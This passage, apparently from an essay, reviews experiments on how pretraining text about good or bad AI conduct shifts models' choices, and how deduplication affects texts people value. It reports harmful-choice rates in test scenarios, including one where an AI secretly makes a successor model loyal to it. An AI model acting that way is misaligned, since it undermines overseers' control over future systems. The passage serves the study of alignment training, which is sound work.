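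In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train one model on 1,000 copies of a sentence stating a value and another on 1,000 differently worded versions with the same total length. After giving both models the same chatbot training, they would separately test recitation of the training text, stated views and actions. No such experiment appears to have been published.

### How much text about AI conduct a model reads

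Other experiments vary how much text about good or bad conduct a model is trained on. In the largest, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. They wrote test scenarios in which an AI could choose an acceptable action or a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to it. For 2,671 of these scenarios, they used language models to generate thousands of articles, stories and other documents about AI systems choosing well or badly in similar situations.

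The table shows how often models chose the harmful action in those scenarios, before and after post-training.

| Added text | When the model read it | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| Good conduct, 5.5 billion tokens | throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good conduct, 0.5 billion tokens | midtraining | 6% | 24% |
| Good conduct, 0.5 billion tokens | after midtraining | 1% | 15% |
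| Bad conduct, 5.5 billion tokens | throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad conduct, 0.5 billion tokens | midtraining | 67% | 45% |
| Bad conduct, 0.5 billion tokens | after midtraining | 74% | 46% |

Before post-training, timing mattered more than amount, since a tenth as much text had a larger effect when the model was trained on it late. After post-training, the model trained on text about good conduct throughout did best, but only slightly better than the one trained on a tenth as much at the very end. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

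The model that read about badly behaved AI systems throughout training ended up choosing the harmful action less often than the model with no added text, so a model doesn't simply adopt whatever it reads most often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct.

Including documents about good conduct throughout training also cut harmful choices from 40% to 6% in another 1,503 scenarios that had no matching documents, as measured before post-training.

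The experiment can't show how exact copies affect a model, because the added text was highly varied, with about 2,800 different documents about good conduct for each of the 2,671 scenarios. Content mattered more than amount in a separate comparison, where about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion helped much less than about 500 million tokens of documents based on the scenarios. The stories had less in common with the test and spent many words on plot and scenery.

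Choosing between two written options is also a weak test of how a model would act. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up this work in March 2026. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of pretraining text as well as the amount. They gave models with 1.7 billion weights safety training, fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary web text and 43.8% for one pretrained only on the safest pages. Adding harmful pages that a language model had rewritten with explanations and warnings lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which harmful requests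 are refused lowered it to 25.1%, and adding articles on the ethics of those requests lowered it to 20.0%.

The last step partly tests the effect of restatement, because the team made the articles by rewriting the refusal dialogues. But the articles also added text and explanation. To separate these effects, researchers could train one model on the dialogues again and another on the same amount of text from new articles.

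### Examples and reasons

Showing someone applying a rule may be more effective than describing the rule many times. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on assignments that demonstrated five of a charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five whether or not they had first been trained on text about the charter. For the two clauses that weren't demonstrated, training on that text raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

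Some of that reading included examples of clerks applying the two clauses. When the team replaced these examples with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models, so they learned less about how to act from description alone. However, the charter is an invented rule for allocating work, and most of these results come from one training run per condition.

Examples of good behaviour aren't always enough either. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in their tests. This reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. The team later matched the results of 85 million tokens of such transcripts with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas. The smaller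 dataset also did better on a broader test of behaviour.

### What deduplication does to texts people value

Deduplication reduces the number of copies of a rule but leaves most discussion of it. For example, if two projects use the same code of conduct with different contact names, the files are near-duplicates and most pipelines would keep only one. The same would usually happen to terms of service that differ only in a company's name.

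How much repetition a deduplication filter removes depends on the form of the text. A filter can remove repeated copies of one translation of the Bible but leave other translations, sermons and short quotations. It can also remove copies of a statute but leave the court opinions that apply it. Most filters don't remove a stock line such as "As an AI language model, I don't have opinions" from otherwise different pages, because the line is too short.

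One argument for deduplication is that the number of copies of a text often depends on how it was published, not on how much people value what it says. A website that creates software projects might add a code of conduct to each one automatically, so ten thousand copies might come from one company's choice of default. Terms of service are common because lawyers reuse them, though few people would count limits on liability among their most important values.

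The argument against deduplication is that people also copy texts because they care about them. A community that adopts a code of conduct has made a decision, even if it copied the wording. Keeping one copy of a declaration that thousands of groups have adopted gives it the same weight as a manifesto that only its author supports.

Much of the evidence of what people value can survive deduplication, because people also write about the texts they care about. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 copies of a scripture passage and 100,000 different texts that discuss it, along with a million copies of a cookie notice and ten texts that discuss the notice. Before deduplication, about nine times as many documents contain or discuss the notice as the passage. If deduplication keeps one copy of each, 100,001 documents contain or discuss the passage, and 11 contain or discuss the notice. In this example, deduplication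 makes the corpus a better guide to what people consider important.

If a community passes on its values mainly through fixed wording, such as a liturgy or an oath, and publishes little discussion of them, deduplication would remove most of what the corpus contains about those values. Restoring the copies would probably mostly improve the model's ability to recite the text. If the results on facts carry over to values, adding translations, commentaries and accounts of how members live by the text would help the model apply it more than restoring the copies would.
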